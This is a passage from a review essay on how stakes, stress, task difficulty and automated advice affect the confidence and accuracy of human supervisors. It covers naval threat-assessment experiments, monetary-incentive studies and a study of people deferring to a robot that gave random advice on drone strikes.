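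The researchers also varied the task load. One group of 20 people faced the 30 events in 20 minutes, with several aircraft on the screen at once. A second group had 30 minutes, and a third had 45 minutes and only one aircraft at a time. Load had no significant effect on accuracy, confidence or the correlation between them. People in the busiest group felt more rushed, but they did not report a significantly higher workload overall, so the experiment provides little evidence about overloaded supervisors.

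### Results for the 60 novices

The percentages in the table treat a rating of 4 out of 5 as 80% sure. The correlations come from a conference paper by Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump (2017), *Measuring the Meta and Cognitive abilities of Air Defence Operators*. Its test statistics for accuracy and confidence are identical to those in the 2018 paper, so the two papers describe the same experiment.

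| Criticality | Right, out of 10 | Total confidence, out of 50 | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Confidence-accuracy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.55 | 37.25 | 35.5% | 74.5% | 39 points | 0.03 |
| Medium | 4.88 | 35.07 | 48.8% | 70.1% | 21 points | 0.00 |
| High | 5.25 | 36.58 | 52.5% | 73.2% | 21 points | 0.06 |

Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points from low to high criticality, while average confidence stayed within a range of about 4 points. Overconfidence therefore fell by almost half, with nearly all of the drop between low and medium criticality. Confidence differed significantly only between those two levels, and was higher at low criticality. The 2018 paper gives an effect size of 0.55 for criticality on confidence, which would be very large, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.055, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

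Adams-White and colleagues describe the overall accuracy of 45% as "just below chance". That would be true with two options, but participants had three, so guessing would be right only a third of the time. Overall, participants clearly did better than that. For low-criticality events, however, they chose the experts' preferred option 35.5% of the time, which is within the margin of error of guessing, yet they were about 75% sure of their answers.

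This also helps explain the near-zero correlation at low criticality, but not the result at high criticality, where participants got more than half the decisions right and the correlation was still only 0.06. Over the whole scenario, their average confidence was 71% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong, so asking them how sure they were would not have helped a commander choose which decisions to check.

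After the scenario, participants rated their own situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening around the ship. These ratings correlated with confidence (0.63) but not significantly with accuracy. People who reported a heavier workload were less confident (−0.42) but not significantly less accurate. Adams-White and colleagues warn that self-rated situation awareness may largely be another measure of confidence. If so, asking supervisors how well they understand a situation adds little to asking how confident they are.

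The experiment also weakens the case for choosing supervisors by personality. The drone study had linked confidence to low neuroticism and high conscientiousness, but neither trait was significantly related to confidence here. Tolerance of ambiguity had a correlation of 0.34 with accuracy, whereas in the drone study it was associated with better resolution.

### Less time and radio chatter

The first experiment in the thesis used the same task, again with 20 seconds per decision. Adams-White tested 90 novices, divided equally between people who did not play video games, people who played for up to seven hours a week and people who played for longer. The experiment extended the 2018 study and may share some of its participants, so the results may not be independent evidence. In the busiest condition, for example, average confidence totals at low, medium and high criticality were 36.70, 32.90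 and 32.45 for the 20 people in the 2018 paper, and 36.45, 32.35 and 32.05 for the 20 non-gamers and lighter gamers in the thesis.

A second experiment gave another 90 novices less time, 10 seconds per decision. Accuracy rose with criticality in both experiments, from 3.69 correct out of ten to 5.26 in the first and from 3.56 to 5.52 in the second. The overconfidence gap fell from 39 points to 25 in the first and from 37 to 20 in the second.

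Halving the time did not significantly affect accuracy, and people did not report a higher workload. Ten seconds was apparently enough to read three options and tick one, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to confidence when supervisors have to act before they have finished thinking.

In a third experiment, participants wore headphones and heard a recording of radio traffic between pilots and air traffic controllers that was unrelated to the task. One group had to listen to it and the other had to ignore it. Listening made the task feel more demanding, but Adams-White found no effect on accuracy, confidence or the correlation between them. Because both groups heard the recording, the experiment tested divided attention and doesn't show whether people would have done better in silence.

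The thesis also bears on the suggestion that gamers keep their resolution under danger when other people lose it. In the 20-second experiment, people who played for more than seven hours a week were on average 81% sure when they were wrong, compared with 67% for non-gamers. Resolution did not differ significantly between gamers and non-gamers in that experiment or the 10-second one, but everyone's resolution was so poor that an advantage for gamers would have been hard to detect.

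### Royal Navy warfare officers

Adams-White gave the task to 22 active Royal Navy officers because untrained students might be expected to misjudge how well they are doing. The officers had recently finished the course for principal warfare officers. On average, they were 33 years old and had served for nine years.

| Criticality | Right, out of 10 | Total confidence, out of 50 | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Confidence-accuracy correlation |
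|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.59 | 45.86 | 25.9% | 91.7% | 66 points | −0.21 |
| Medium | 6.27 | 43.86 | 62.7% | 87.7% | 25 points | 0.02 |
| High | 5.59 | 44.82 | 55.9% | 89.6% | 34 points | 0.18 |

On average, the officers got 14.3 of the 30 decisions right, and the novices in the 20-second experiment got 13.5. Years of service and a specialist course seem to have added less than one right answer. The officers' average confidence was 90%, compared with 74% for the novices. Like the novices, the officers were about as confident when they were wrong (90.3%) as when they were right (89.5%).

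The score at low criticality suggests that something was wrong with the test, so these results may be less alarming than they look. The officers got 26% of those decisions right, when guessing would have given them 33%. The shortfall is about two standard errors, so it could be chance. If it is real, something other than ignorance must have made the officers favour options that the experts had marked as wrong.

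Adams-White suggests that the scenario may have been as new to the officers as it was to the students, or that the officers may have been trying to "fight" it because it did not behave as they expected. The scoring seems at least as likely a cause. In one low-criticality event, a new track appears on the screen with data that fit a civil aircraft in its lane. The options are to examine the track's data, check that the aircraft is following the lane, or carry out an air "investigate" procedure. Only the first counts as right. The second seems harmless, but an officer who chose it with extreme confidence would count as badly overconfident.

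The officers' results look better when the low-criticality events are excluded. They got 59% of the medium- and high-criticality decisions right, compared with 49% for the novices in the 20-second experiment, so their training did help where mistakes would matter more. But they were also slightly more overconfident on those decisions. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 29 points, compared with about 25 for the novices.

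### Whether criticality improved resolution

Adams-White states in the thesis abstract that higher criticality made people better at telling their accurate responses from their inaccurate ones. The experiments give this claim mixed support. The last column of the table gives the probability that chance alone would produce differences in the correlation as large as those between the three levels of criticality.

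| Experiment | People | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Novices in the 2018 paper, 20 seconds | 60 | 0.54 |
| Novices in the thesis, 20 seconds | 90 | 0.59 |
| Novices in the thesis, 10 seconds | 90 | 0.045 |
| The two thesis experiments combined | 180 | 0.096 |
| Royal Navy officers, 20 seconds | 22 | 0.022 |

The 10-second experiment and the one with officers support the claim. In the 10-second experiment, the average correlation was −0.02 at low criticality, 0.02 at medium and 0.11 at high. In both experiments, however, the difference between low and high criticality narrowly missed significance after Adams-White corrected for multiple comparisons. Adams-White had also predicted that resolution would get worse as criticality rose in both experiments.

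The other experiments, including the one with radio traffic, found no effect of criticality on resolution. The general discussion in the thesis is more cautious than the abstract and reports a significant difference only in the 10-second experiment.

When Adams-White combined the two experiments, the time limit did not significantly change the effect of criticality on the correlation. So although the effect was significant with 10 seconds and not with 20, the experiments don't show that it depends on time pressure.

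As in the drone study, the correlations for individual people are too noisy to be useful, but the average over the 90 people in the 10-second experiment is more reliable. At high criticality, the average had a 95% margin of error of about 0.07, so these novices probably had a little insight into their mistakes. Given one right and one wrong decision, they would have been more confident in the right one only about 56% of the time.

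The statistics in the 2018 paper imply that it analysed the correlation between confidence and accuracy for only 52 of the 60 participants. The other eight were probably excluded because their correlation was undefined for at least one level of criticality. If some of them never varied their confidence, excluding them could make the group look slightly better than it was.

Resolution was poor at every level and may have improved a little with criticality. In the drone study, the correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.40 at low danger to 0.07 at high danger. The naval novices were already close to 0.07 or below it at every level, so they had almost no resolution to lose, and their results cannot show that people keep their insight as decisions become more dangerous. The naval experiments conflict with the drone study mainly over accuracy, and over the overconfidence gap that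 depends on it.

### Why accuracy moved in opposite directions

Accuracy rose with criticality in the 2018 paper, in every experiment in the thesis and among the officers. It also rose slightly, but not significantly, in a pilot study with 11 students. But all these people faced the same 30 events, so the repetitions show that other people would respond to those events in much the same way, not that other critical decisions would be easier than other routine ones. If the experts' answers to a few low-criticality events were odd, every experiment would have reproduced the same pattern. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, funded the research, and Adams-White and colleagues state that this prevents them from sharing the data, so other researchers cannot check the results event by event.

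Difficulty is the simplest explanation for the conflict. The drone researchers deliberately made dangerous decisions harder, while in the naval task the least critical decisions turned out to be the hardest. If difficulty is the full explanation, the overconfidence gap should vary with accuracy in both studies, regardless of the stakes. The next table lists the six conditions in order of accuracy.

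| Condition | Share right | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, medium danger | 76% | 4 points |
| Drone, low danger | 73% | 8 points |
| Drone, high danger | 62% | 13 points |
| Naval, high criticality | 52.5% | 21 points |
| Naval, medium criticality | 48.8% | 21 points |
| Naval, low criticality | 35.5% | 39 points |

As accuracy falls, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows or stays level at every step in the table, while the levels of danger and criticality follow no consistent order. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, by Merkle's arithmetic, this pattern must appear when confidence varies much less than accuracy. Across the six conditions, average confidence ranged only from 70% to 81%, while accuracy ranged from 36% to 76%. The two studies also used different rating scales. Still, the gaps can be explained without an effect of stakes.

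How the experts defined the right answers might explain why routine naval decisions were harder than critical ones. They called an event less critical if a wrong decision would do little harm. In such events, the three options probably lead to similar results, and choosing the "best" one is partly a matter of taste. Adams-White and colleagues describe the options as "of reasonable equivalence". When a fighter is closing on the ship, a poor option is more likely to stand out. In the drone study, participants could always choose between leaving the automation in control and taking over, so the options differed substantially even when little was at stake.

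If this explanation is right, experts working separately would disagree most about the low-criticality events. The officers' score of 26% on those events is consistent with this. A second panel of experts could test the explanation by answering all 30 questions without seeing the first panel's choices. The researchers could also give partial credit for choices nearly as good as the best one, which would remove much of the rise in accuracy with criticality if the explanation is right.

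Another possible explanation is that hostile encounters give clearer cues. A hostile aircraft has its own symbol on the radar screen, and its course and speed also show what it is doing. A drone in trouble may give its supervisor conflicting readings, like those that confused the crew of Air France 447. Clearer cues should make people more confident as well as more accurate, but the novices in the 2018 paper were no more confident at high criticality than at low.

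Participants' confidence may have depended on how easily they could identify an aircraft. Confidence was lowest at medium criticality in the 2018 paper, in both timed experiments and among the officers, and the example of a medium event is an unidentified aircraft. An airliner in its lane is easy to recognise, which may have made people feel sure, but they could recognise it without knowing which of three harmless responses the experts preferred. If this is right, people were partly rating how well they understood the situation, when they had been asked whether they had chosen the best action. That would explain their high confidence in wrong answers, and supervisors of other machines could easily make the same mistake.

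Practice may also explain some of the rise. Adams-White mentions that the low-criticality decisions generally came earlier in the scenario, so novices would have had more practice by the time they met the more critical ones. The drone study avoided this problem by putting one event from each criticality level into every phase of the flight. If practice matters, accuracy should rise during the scenario even among events of the same criticality. The rise with criticality should also be largest in the slowest condition, where the aircraft appeared one after another and the one that kept flying towards the ship came last. Among the 180 novices in the two timed experiments, people in the slowest condition got 2.5 more decisions right at high criticality than at low, compared with about 1.5 in the middle condition and 1.4 in the busiest. This fits the prediction, but the differences between conditions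 were not statistically significant. Practice also can't fully explain the rise, because the officers should have needed less of it and yet showed a larger rise, of 3.0.

Adams-White and colleagues suggest that people put more attention and effort into decisions with serious consequences. They cite earlier research in which people performed better on tasks they considered important. This is the only one of these explanations in which the stakes themselves improve accuracy. It would also explain why accuracy rose more in the slowest condition, where people had more attention to spare.

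Other results count against extra effort as the explanation. If extra effort takes time, halving the time limit should have reduced its benefit, but the difference between high and low criticality was 1.6 decisions with 20 seconds and 2.0 with 10 seconds. A lack of effort could lower the officers' score on routine events to the level of guessing, but not below it. The drone supervisors also had reason to try harder when the danger was high, and they did worse. Effort may still have helped them, but by less than the added difficulty hurt them. Extra effort would probably have lengthened decisions on the critical events, but participants answered in paper booklets, which did not record decision times.

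## Laboratory experiments that change only the stakes or only the confidence

In the drone and naval simulators, the dangerous and safe decisions involved different problems, so differences in difficulty could explain the results. Psychologists and economists have run simpler experiments in which everyone faces the same kind of problem and only the stakes change. The stakes are nearly always money, and the problems are very different from flying a drone.

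### Winning or losing a euro

*Two sides of the same coin* (Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 104 people, mostly university students. In each trial, participants saw two striped patches for 150 milliseconds and chose the one with the higher contrast. After they chose, the screen showed the stake, such as one euro to win, one euro to lose, or nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. Because they saw the stake only after choosing, it could not affect their accuracy, so any change in the overconfidence gap had to come from their confidence.

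The payment rule rewarded honest ratings. After each rating, the computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. If the number was below the rating, participants won if their choice had been right. If it was above the rating, their choice no longer counted, and the computer ran a lottery with that percentage chance of winning. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of being right but says 90%. If the computer draws 80, they are stuck with their 70% chance when they could have had an 80% lottery. Saying 50% is also a mistake, because a draw of 60 would then replace their 70% chance with a worse one. For a rating x and a true chance c of being right, the rule gives:

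chance of winning = 1 − c + c² − (x − c)²

This is highest when x equals c. In trials with a possible loss, "winning" meant keeping the euro.

| Experiment | People | Amounts at stake | Change in confidence per euro | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | €1 or nothing | 2.1 points | Better with a stake than without |
| 2, paid for accurate ratings | 21 | €1 or nothing | 2.5 points | Better with a stake than without |
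| 2, paid for correct choices | the same 21 | €1 or nothing | 1.9 points | No clear change |
| 3 | 35 | 10 cents or €1 | 1.0 point, plus 4.0 between losses and gains | No clear change with the amount |
| 4 | 24 | 10 cents, €1 or €2 | 0.8 points for gains, 1.2 for losses | No clear change with the amount |

In the first experiment, people were about 4 points more confident in their choices when they could win a euro than when they could lose one. They were already 11 points overconfident with nothing at stake, so a possible gain made their calibration worse and a possible loss made it better. The prospect of a loss may make people better judges, or it may only lower their ratings, which would help people who start too high and harm people who start too low. Lebreton and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and suggest repeating the experiment with a task on which people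 are underconfident.

Danger mostly means possible losses, so on this evidence it should make supervisors slightly less overconfident. The growing overconfidence gap in the drone experiment is therefore more likely to be caused by difficulty than by the stakes.

Having a euro at stake, whether to win or to lose, improved resolution (how well confidence distinguishes right choices from wrong ones), but only when participants earned money for accurate confidence ratings. When they earned it for correct choices, resolution did not improve, although gains and losses still biased their confidence. Supervisors are in the second situation, because their employers care whether the aircraft lands safely and rarely reward accurate confidence ratings.

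The third experiment varied the amount at stake separately from whether people could win or lose it. By the estimates in the table, people were about 4 points surer with 10 cents to win than with 10 cents to lose, and about 6 points surer when the amount was a euro. Whether they could win or lose made most of the difference, since raising the amount tenfold added only about 2 points. If this carries over to real operations, how a supervisor thinks about a task could affect their confidence as much as how dangerous it is. A drone crew who see a strike as a chance to destroy a target might feel surer than a crew who think mainly about killing the wrong people, even with the same evidence.

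Under the payment formula, a bias of 2 or 3 points lowers the chance of winning more for someone who is already overconfident, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Three extra points of confidence lower that chance by about 0.1 of a percentage point for a person with perfect calibration, and by about 0.75 for someone who is already 11 points too sure.

### Replications and conflicting results

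Later experiments have mostly confirmed that possible gains raise confidence, but have given little support to the improvement in resolution. In *Reducing cheap talk?*, Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025) ran two experiments with a total of 257 people. Participants studied 60 words and predicted after each one how likely they were to recall it later. Everyone earned money for recalling words, and half could also gain or lose up to 5 cents per word, depending on how accurate their predictions were.

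That offer raised the average prediction from 38% to 50% in the first experiment and from 44% to 53% in the second, without improving memory. It left participants with overconfidence gaps of 14 and 9 points, compared with almost no gap among those who did not get the offer. Resolution improved in the first experiment but not significantly in the second. Participants could win money as well as lose it, so the lower confidence that Lebreton and colleagues found with pure losses may not appear in every situation where people have something to lose.

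The second experiment also varied the size of the letters. People expected to remember large words better, but size made no clear difference to their recall, and the money did not significantly weaken this illusion. Control stations make some messages larger or brighter than others, and higher stakes may not stop a supervisor from giving those messages too much weight.

Bröder and colleagues count work by Monja Hoven and others as a failure to replicate the improvement in resolution. However, *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, by Hoven, Brunner and colleagues, used a version of the task that rewarded correct choices rather than accurate ratings. Lebreton and colleagues had also found no improvement under that rule, so the two results may not conflict.

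Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, found a weaker bias when people judged something they had not chosen themselves. A supervisor who approves a machine's plan is between choosing and not choosing, because the machine made the plan but the supervisor decided to accept it.

The results conflict most clearly on losses. In *The effect of incentives on intertemporal choice*, people chose between sums of money at different dates, and incentives raised their confidence whether the sums were gains or losses. These choices depend on personal preference and have no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra confidence was misplaced.

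### More than a month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested stakes much higher than a euro with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The bonus for a right answer was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for some students and 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income, for others. The researchers randomly chose which sessions offered the large bonus.

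The students worked on problems that people are known to get wrong. In one of them, 1% of women screened at 40 have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The students had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and test positive, while about 95 test positive without having it, so the answer is 8 ÷ 103, or about 8%. A supervisor needs the same reasoning when an alarm goes off for a rare fault. Only 11% of answers came within 5 percentage points of the correct figure when the problems used percentages, compared with 26% when they used counts of people.

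Students with the large bonus spent 39% longer on each question, but they did significantly better only on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, where accuracy rose from 38% to 48%. An example is finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost 110 shillings and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. On the other problems, the large bonus made little or no difference. For the mammogram type of problem stated in percentages, the results rule out an improvement of more than about 4 points. Experimental economists and graduate-level students had predicted that accuracy would improve by about a quarter.

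Enke and colleagues conclude that effort helps when people only have to resist a first impulse, but does little when they don't know how to approach the problem. Adams-White and colleagues had suggested that extra effort made people more accurate on critical naval decisions. The Nairobi students also tried harder, but this rarely improved their answers, even though they had unlimited time and the naval participants had at most 20 seconds. A supervisor who misunderstands how an autopilot works will probably not figure it out just because lives depend on it.

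The large bonus also raised the students' confidence very little, if at all. They rated it at the end of the session on a scale from 0 to 7, and the averages for the different types of problem were between 4.6 and 6.2. If confidence kept rising by a point or two for every euro, a $130 bonus would have sent everyone to the top of the scale. So the effect that Lebreton and colleagues found must either level off quickly or depend on people seeing the stake just before each rating. We therefore cannot estimate the effect of a possible death by multiplying the effect of a euro.

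### When one answer is worth more than the other

In all these experiments, a correct answer was worth the same whichever option was correct. Supervisors usually face unequal payoffs, which should change their threshold for stepping in but not their estimate of how likely a hazard is.

Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, tested whether people separate probability from reward when judging their confidence. Participants judged whether a striped patch was tilted left or right, then reported high or low confidence. Between sessions, the researchers changed how common each tilt was and how many points participants earned for correctly identifying it. People should be more confident when they answer "left" if left tilts are more common, because that is evidence about the tilt. Extra points for "left" should lead them to choose it more often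 but not to feel surer of it.

None of the participants fully followed this pattern. Most either ignored both the odds and the points when rating their confidence or let both affect it. Those in the second group were surer of an answer partly because it was worth more points.

Signal detection theory shows how the second group went wrong. Suppose the evidence on each trial is a number, negative if the patch looks tilted left and positive if it looks tilted right. When both tilts are equally common and earn the same points, the best rule is to answer "right" whenever the number is above zero. If a correct "left" earns three times as many points, the best cut-off moves to:

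cut-off = ln 3 ÷ d′

where d′ is the person's ability to tell the two tilts apart. At this cut-off, the chance that the patch is tilted right is 75%, and the two answers have the same expected reward. Now take a patch that gives no evidence either way, with a value of exactly zero. The participant should answer "left" for the points and report low confidence, because the chance of being right is only 50%. But people in the second group judged their confidence by the distance from the shifted cut-off. Measured from there, zero is well over to the left, so they could feel quite sure of what was really a coin toss.

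The Psychonomic Society's *Do bounties make you more confident about how you perceive the world?* gives the example of an airport screener who is rewarded for flagging bags and might then become more confident that the flagged bags need searching. Similarly, a supervisor who steps in at the slightest sign of trouble, because a missed hazard could be fatal, may come to believe that the trouble is real, which could make it harder to hand control back. The same mistake would make a supervisor unsure about leaving the machine alone when it is almost certainly safe. The drone experiment shows no sign of this pattern, but it had too few manual events to rule it out.

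In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) told 319 participants in some trials that one answer was three times as likely to be right, and in others that it would earn three times as many points. In theory, both should shift the cut-off for choosing that answer by the same amount, but participants shifted it less for the points than for the odds. Supervisors may likewise adjust too little when missing a hazard becomes more harmful, even if they judge the chance of a hazard correctly. The researchers also note that several recent studies found that rewards influenced most participants' confidence. Their own experiment doesn't replicate that finding, because it did not ask for confidence ratings when rewards were unequal.

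### Stress and resolution

Danger can also cause stress, which a stake of a few cents probably does not. In *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015) measured the stress hormone cortisol in the saliva of 120 Chilean students after they had given a talk and done mental arithmetic in front of unfriendly judges. A year later, the researchers tested 27 of these students, nine each with strong, medium and weak cortisol responses. The students did 320 trials of a visual task and rated their confidence. Halfway through, an experimenter told them there was "a problem with your responses".

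All three groups were about equally accurate and equally confident, and on average their calibration was close to perfect. But resolution was lower in the groups with stronger cortisol responses. The area under the type 2 ROC curve was 0.78 for the students with the weakest response, 0.73 for the middle group and 0.68 for those with the strongest, where 0.5 is chance.

The experiment compared people with different cortisol responses instead of varying the stress on the same people, so some other trait that goes with a strong response could explain the difference. Reyes and colleagues think acute stress is the more likely cause, partly because the high responders' heart rates also varied more during the visual task. But with nine people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

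*Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* comes closer to showing cause and effect. The experimenters gave 46 men either 20 milligrams of hydrocortisone, the drug form of cortisol, or a placebo. The drug made the men worse at judging their own performance in a visual task, but it didn't affect the performance itself or make them feel stressed.

If the same thing happens in an emergency, supervisors could make decisions as well as usual but be less able to tell which ones are wrong, which would make their reports of doubt less reliable. They might not notice the change, and neither would an employer who checked only their accuracy and average confidence. However, stress is unlikely to explain the fall in the correlation in the drone experiment, because its participants had little to fear.

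### Raising confidence to see whether people take more risks

The opposite experiment changes people's confidence and measures the risks they take. Researchers often cite *How Believing in Ourselves Increases Risk Taking* (Krueger and Dickson, 1994) for the claim that overconfidence leads to risky choices. The experiment used feedback on past risk-taking to lead some people to believe that they were very competent at making decisions, and others to believe that they were not. Those led to believe they were competent saw more opportunities and fewer threats in a risky choice than the others did, and they took more risks.

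Krueger and Dickson influenced people's beliefs directly, so their result is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between confidence and risk-taking. It also suggests how the effect works, since the feedback changed how people saw the choice as well as what they did.

But the experiment shows an effect of raised confidence, which isn't the same as overconfidence. The difference in risk-taking doesn't show which group judged its ability more accurately. The people told they were competent may have become overconfident, or the others may have become too timid. Some risks are also worth taking, so taking more of them isn't necessarily a mistake. The feedback also changed people's general belief in their ability, while a supervisor's decision to step in depends on how sure they feel about a particular situation.

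It isn't obvious whether a supervisor takes more risk by intervening or by leaving the machine alone, since the machine might fail but the supervisor might fly worse than the autopilot. Operators who trust their own skill more than the automation tend to keep manual control, so praising their skill could lead them to intervene more often. An experiment on overconfidence itself would have to raise people's confidence in particular decisions without changing their accuracy, then count how often they failed to intervene when the payoffs justified it.

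### Whether money can stand in for danger to life

The best argument for applying these results to dangerous work is that even ten cents or a euro was enough to bias people's confidence, including when the payment did not depend on the confidence ratings. In the one experiment that compared gains and losses directly, losses had about 50% more effect per euro. A larger loss could easily have a larger effect. Remote operators are also like people in a laboratory in that they are not in danger themselves. They are responsible for what happens to someone else, which may be closer to losing money than to sitting in an aircraft that is about to crash.

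The best argument against applying these results to dangerous decisions is that danger affects people in ways that small sums of money don't. Lebreton and colleagues warn that higher stakes may cause physical arousal, which can affect confidence. In their experiments, a stake improved resolution or left it unchanged, whereas cortisol appears to worsen it, and a real emergency may involve both high stakes and raised cortisol. Experimenters can offer a student a month's income but could hardly take that much away, so the research covers large gains but only small losses, none of them close to a possible death.

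These experiments seem to be a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size. Supervisors probably do let payoffs influence how sure they feel, and high stakes probably won't correct a mistaken understanding of the machine. But the experiments can't show whether a supervisor's confidence would shift by 2 points or 20 when lives are at risk. Even the direction is uncertain for resolution, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct judgments from incorrect ones.

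## Threat decisions made with an automated adviser

In most of these laboratory experiments, people made judgments alone. Real supervisors often also see a machine's recommendation, which may match or contradict their own judgment. Giving that recommendation the right weight should improve both their accuracy and their confidence, but giving it too much makes their confidence depend on a machine that may be wrong.

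### A robot that gave random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran two experiments on simulated drone strikes, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 American adults online. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely").

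A robot then agreed or disagreed. Participants answered again, rated their confidence again, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They never learned whether they had been right. The robot told them that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs. It actually processed no images, and it disagreed on half of the trials whether or not the participant was right.

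| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision to fire or withdraw after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Average confidence before advice | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Change in confidence: robot agreed, answer kept | +16.0 | +16.1 |
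| Change in confidence: robot disagreed, answer kept | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Change in confidence: robot disagreed, answer changed | −0.5 | +4.0 |

People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed with them. They changed it more than half the time when the robot disagreed, and in the first experiment their accuracy on those trials fell by 18 percentage points. Because the robot disagreed on half of the trials, accuracy over the whole task fell by about 9 points.

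The students did keep some of their own judgement. The published rates imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The final accuracy of 41% in the second experiment is harder to explain. If people had started at 65% and reversed 67% of their answers, right and wrong alike, they would have ended at 45%. Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to reverse right answers than wrong ones, which should have left them above 45%. Perhaps people happened to start more accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed. The data are public, so other researchers can check this.

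The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a wall. In the second, people changed their answer 68% of the time when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65% of the time when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box. This result is relevant to control stations, where advice usually looks more like the text box.

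### How agreement and disagreement changed confidence

Because the robot's advice was random, its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right. It still raised confidence by 16 points.

The table understates the effect of disagreement, which looks smaller there. People who kept their answer had been the most confident at the start, at about 66 on the scale, compared with 49 or 50 for those who switched. Those who switched were about as confident in their new answer as they had been in the opposite one, so their confidence in the original answer fell much more than the small changes in the table suggest.

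In the first experiment, confidence rose relative to accuracy whether the robot agreed or disagreed. After agreement, confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy stayed the same. After disagreement, accuracy fell by 18 points, but confidence fell by only about 4, averaged over students who kept their answer and those who changed it. Whether this made calibration better or worse depends on what the ratings meant. If a rating of 55 meant 55% sure, the students started about 17 points underconfident, and the robot's random advice happened to bring their confidence close to their accuracy. If a rating of 0 meant a guess with a 50% chance of being right, they started about 6 points overconfident, and the gap grew to about 14 points after agreement and 22 after disagreement.

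People were nevertheless less confident in the decisions that the robot had made worse. In the first experiment, average final confidence was about 71 after agreement, when 72% of answers were right, and about 52 after disagreement, when 54% were right. A commander who had the least confident decisions reviewed would have caught many of the mistakes. Participants were unsure when they followed bad advice, but they still acted on it.

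How bad this is depends on the consequences of each choice. Participants believed that sparing an enemy would also kill civilians, so it made sense for them to fire on a target that was slightly more likely to be hostile than not. A real crew can often wait for more information. If killing civilians is much worse than letting a target go, a confidence of about 50 is far too low to justify firing.

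### Trust in the machine against confidence in oneself

The rule that people hand over to automation when they trust it more than themselves comes from a model Lee and Moray proposed in the early 1990s. They based it on experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, which people could run by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, point out that the rule explains why people sometimes used unreliable automation when a fault made the plant too hard to manage by hand, since even a poor controller was then of some help.

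For a decision between two equally likely options, this rule is also what probability theory recommends. Let c be the chance that the person is right and a the chance that the machine is right, and assume that they make their mistakes independently. If they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so:

chance that the person is right = c(1 − a) ÷ [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If the machine disagrees, a person's confidence in their original answer should fall below 50% whenever they believe the machine's accuracy is higher than their initial confidence. Someone who is 60% sure and believes the machine is right 80% of the time should drop to 27% after a disagreement and change their answer. If the machine agrees, they should rise to 86%. If the machine is right only half the time, like Holbrook's robot, their confidence should stay at 60% whether it agrees or disagrees.

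The participants in Holbrook's second experiment seem to have followed this rule. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the robot's ability to do the task 3.8 and their own 2.9. People who rated the robot higher relative to themselves changed their answers more often. Deferring to the robot was reasonable given what they believed, but they were wrong to believe that the robot was good at the task.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often, but 12 trials gave them little chance to do so. A student who was right 72% of the time would expect a robot that was right 90% of the time to agree on about eight of the 12 trials, and this one agreed on six. Someone who felt they were only guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree half the time.

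If the students had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiments, but with a robot that was right 80% of the time, their accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 80%. Deferring this often would have improved their accuracy only if the robot was right more than about 66% of the time. So the experiments show that people readily trust a machine they know almost nothing about, but not that deferring to machines is generally a mistake.

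The comparison between trust and self-confidence is less clear-cut in real control rooms. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced railway signallers in four British control centres, where software sets the routes for trains. The signallers rarely switch the software off, but they often step in briefly to force or prevent a particular decision, so they choose between themselves and the software case by case. The strongest factor in their trust was how well they understood what the software was doing, whereas in laboratory studies the reliability and competence of automation have usually mattered most. This makes sense if supervisors mainly need to judge whether to trust the software in a particular situation.

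### Knowledge of AI and skill at the task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI are better at deciding when to rely on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use three features, such as the shape of the tail, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see all the features clearly. After they answered, a human analyst or an AI system recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

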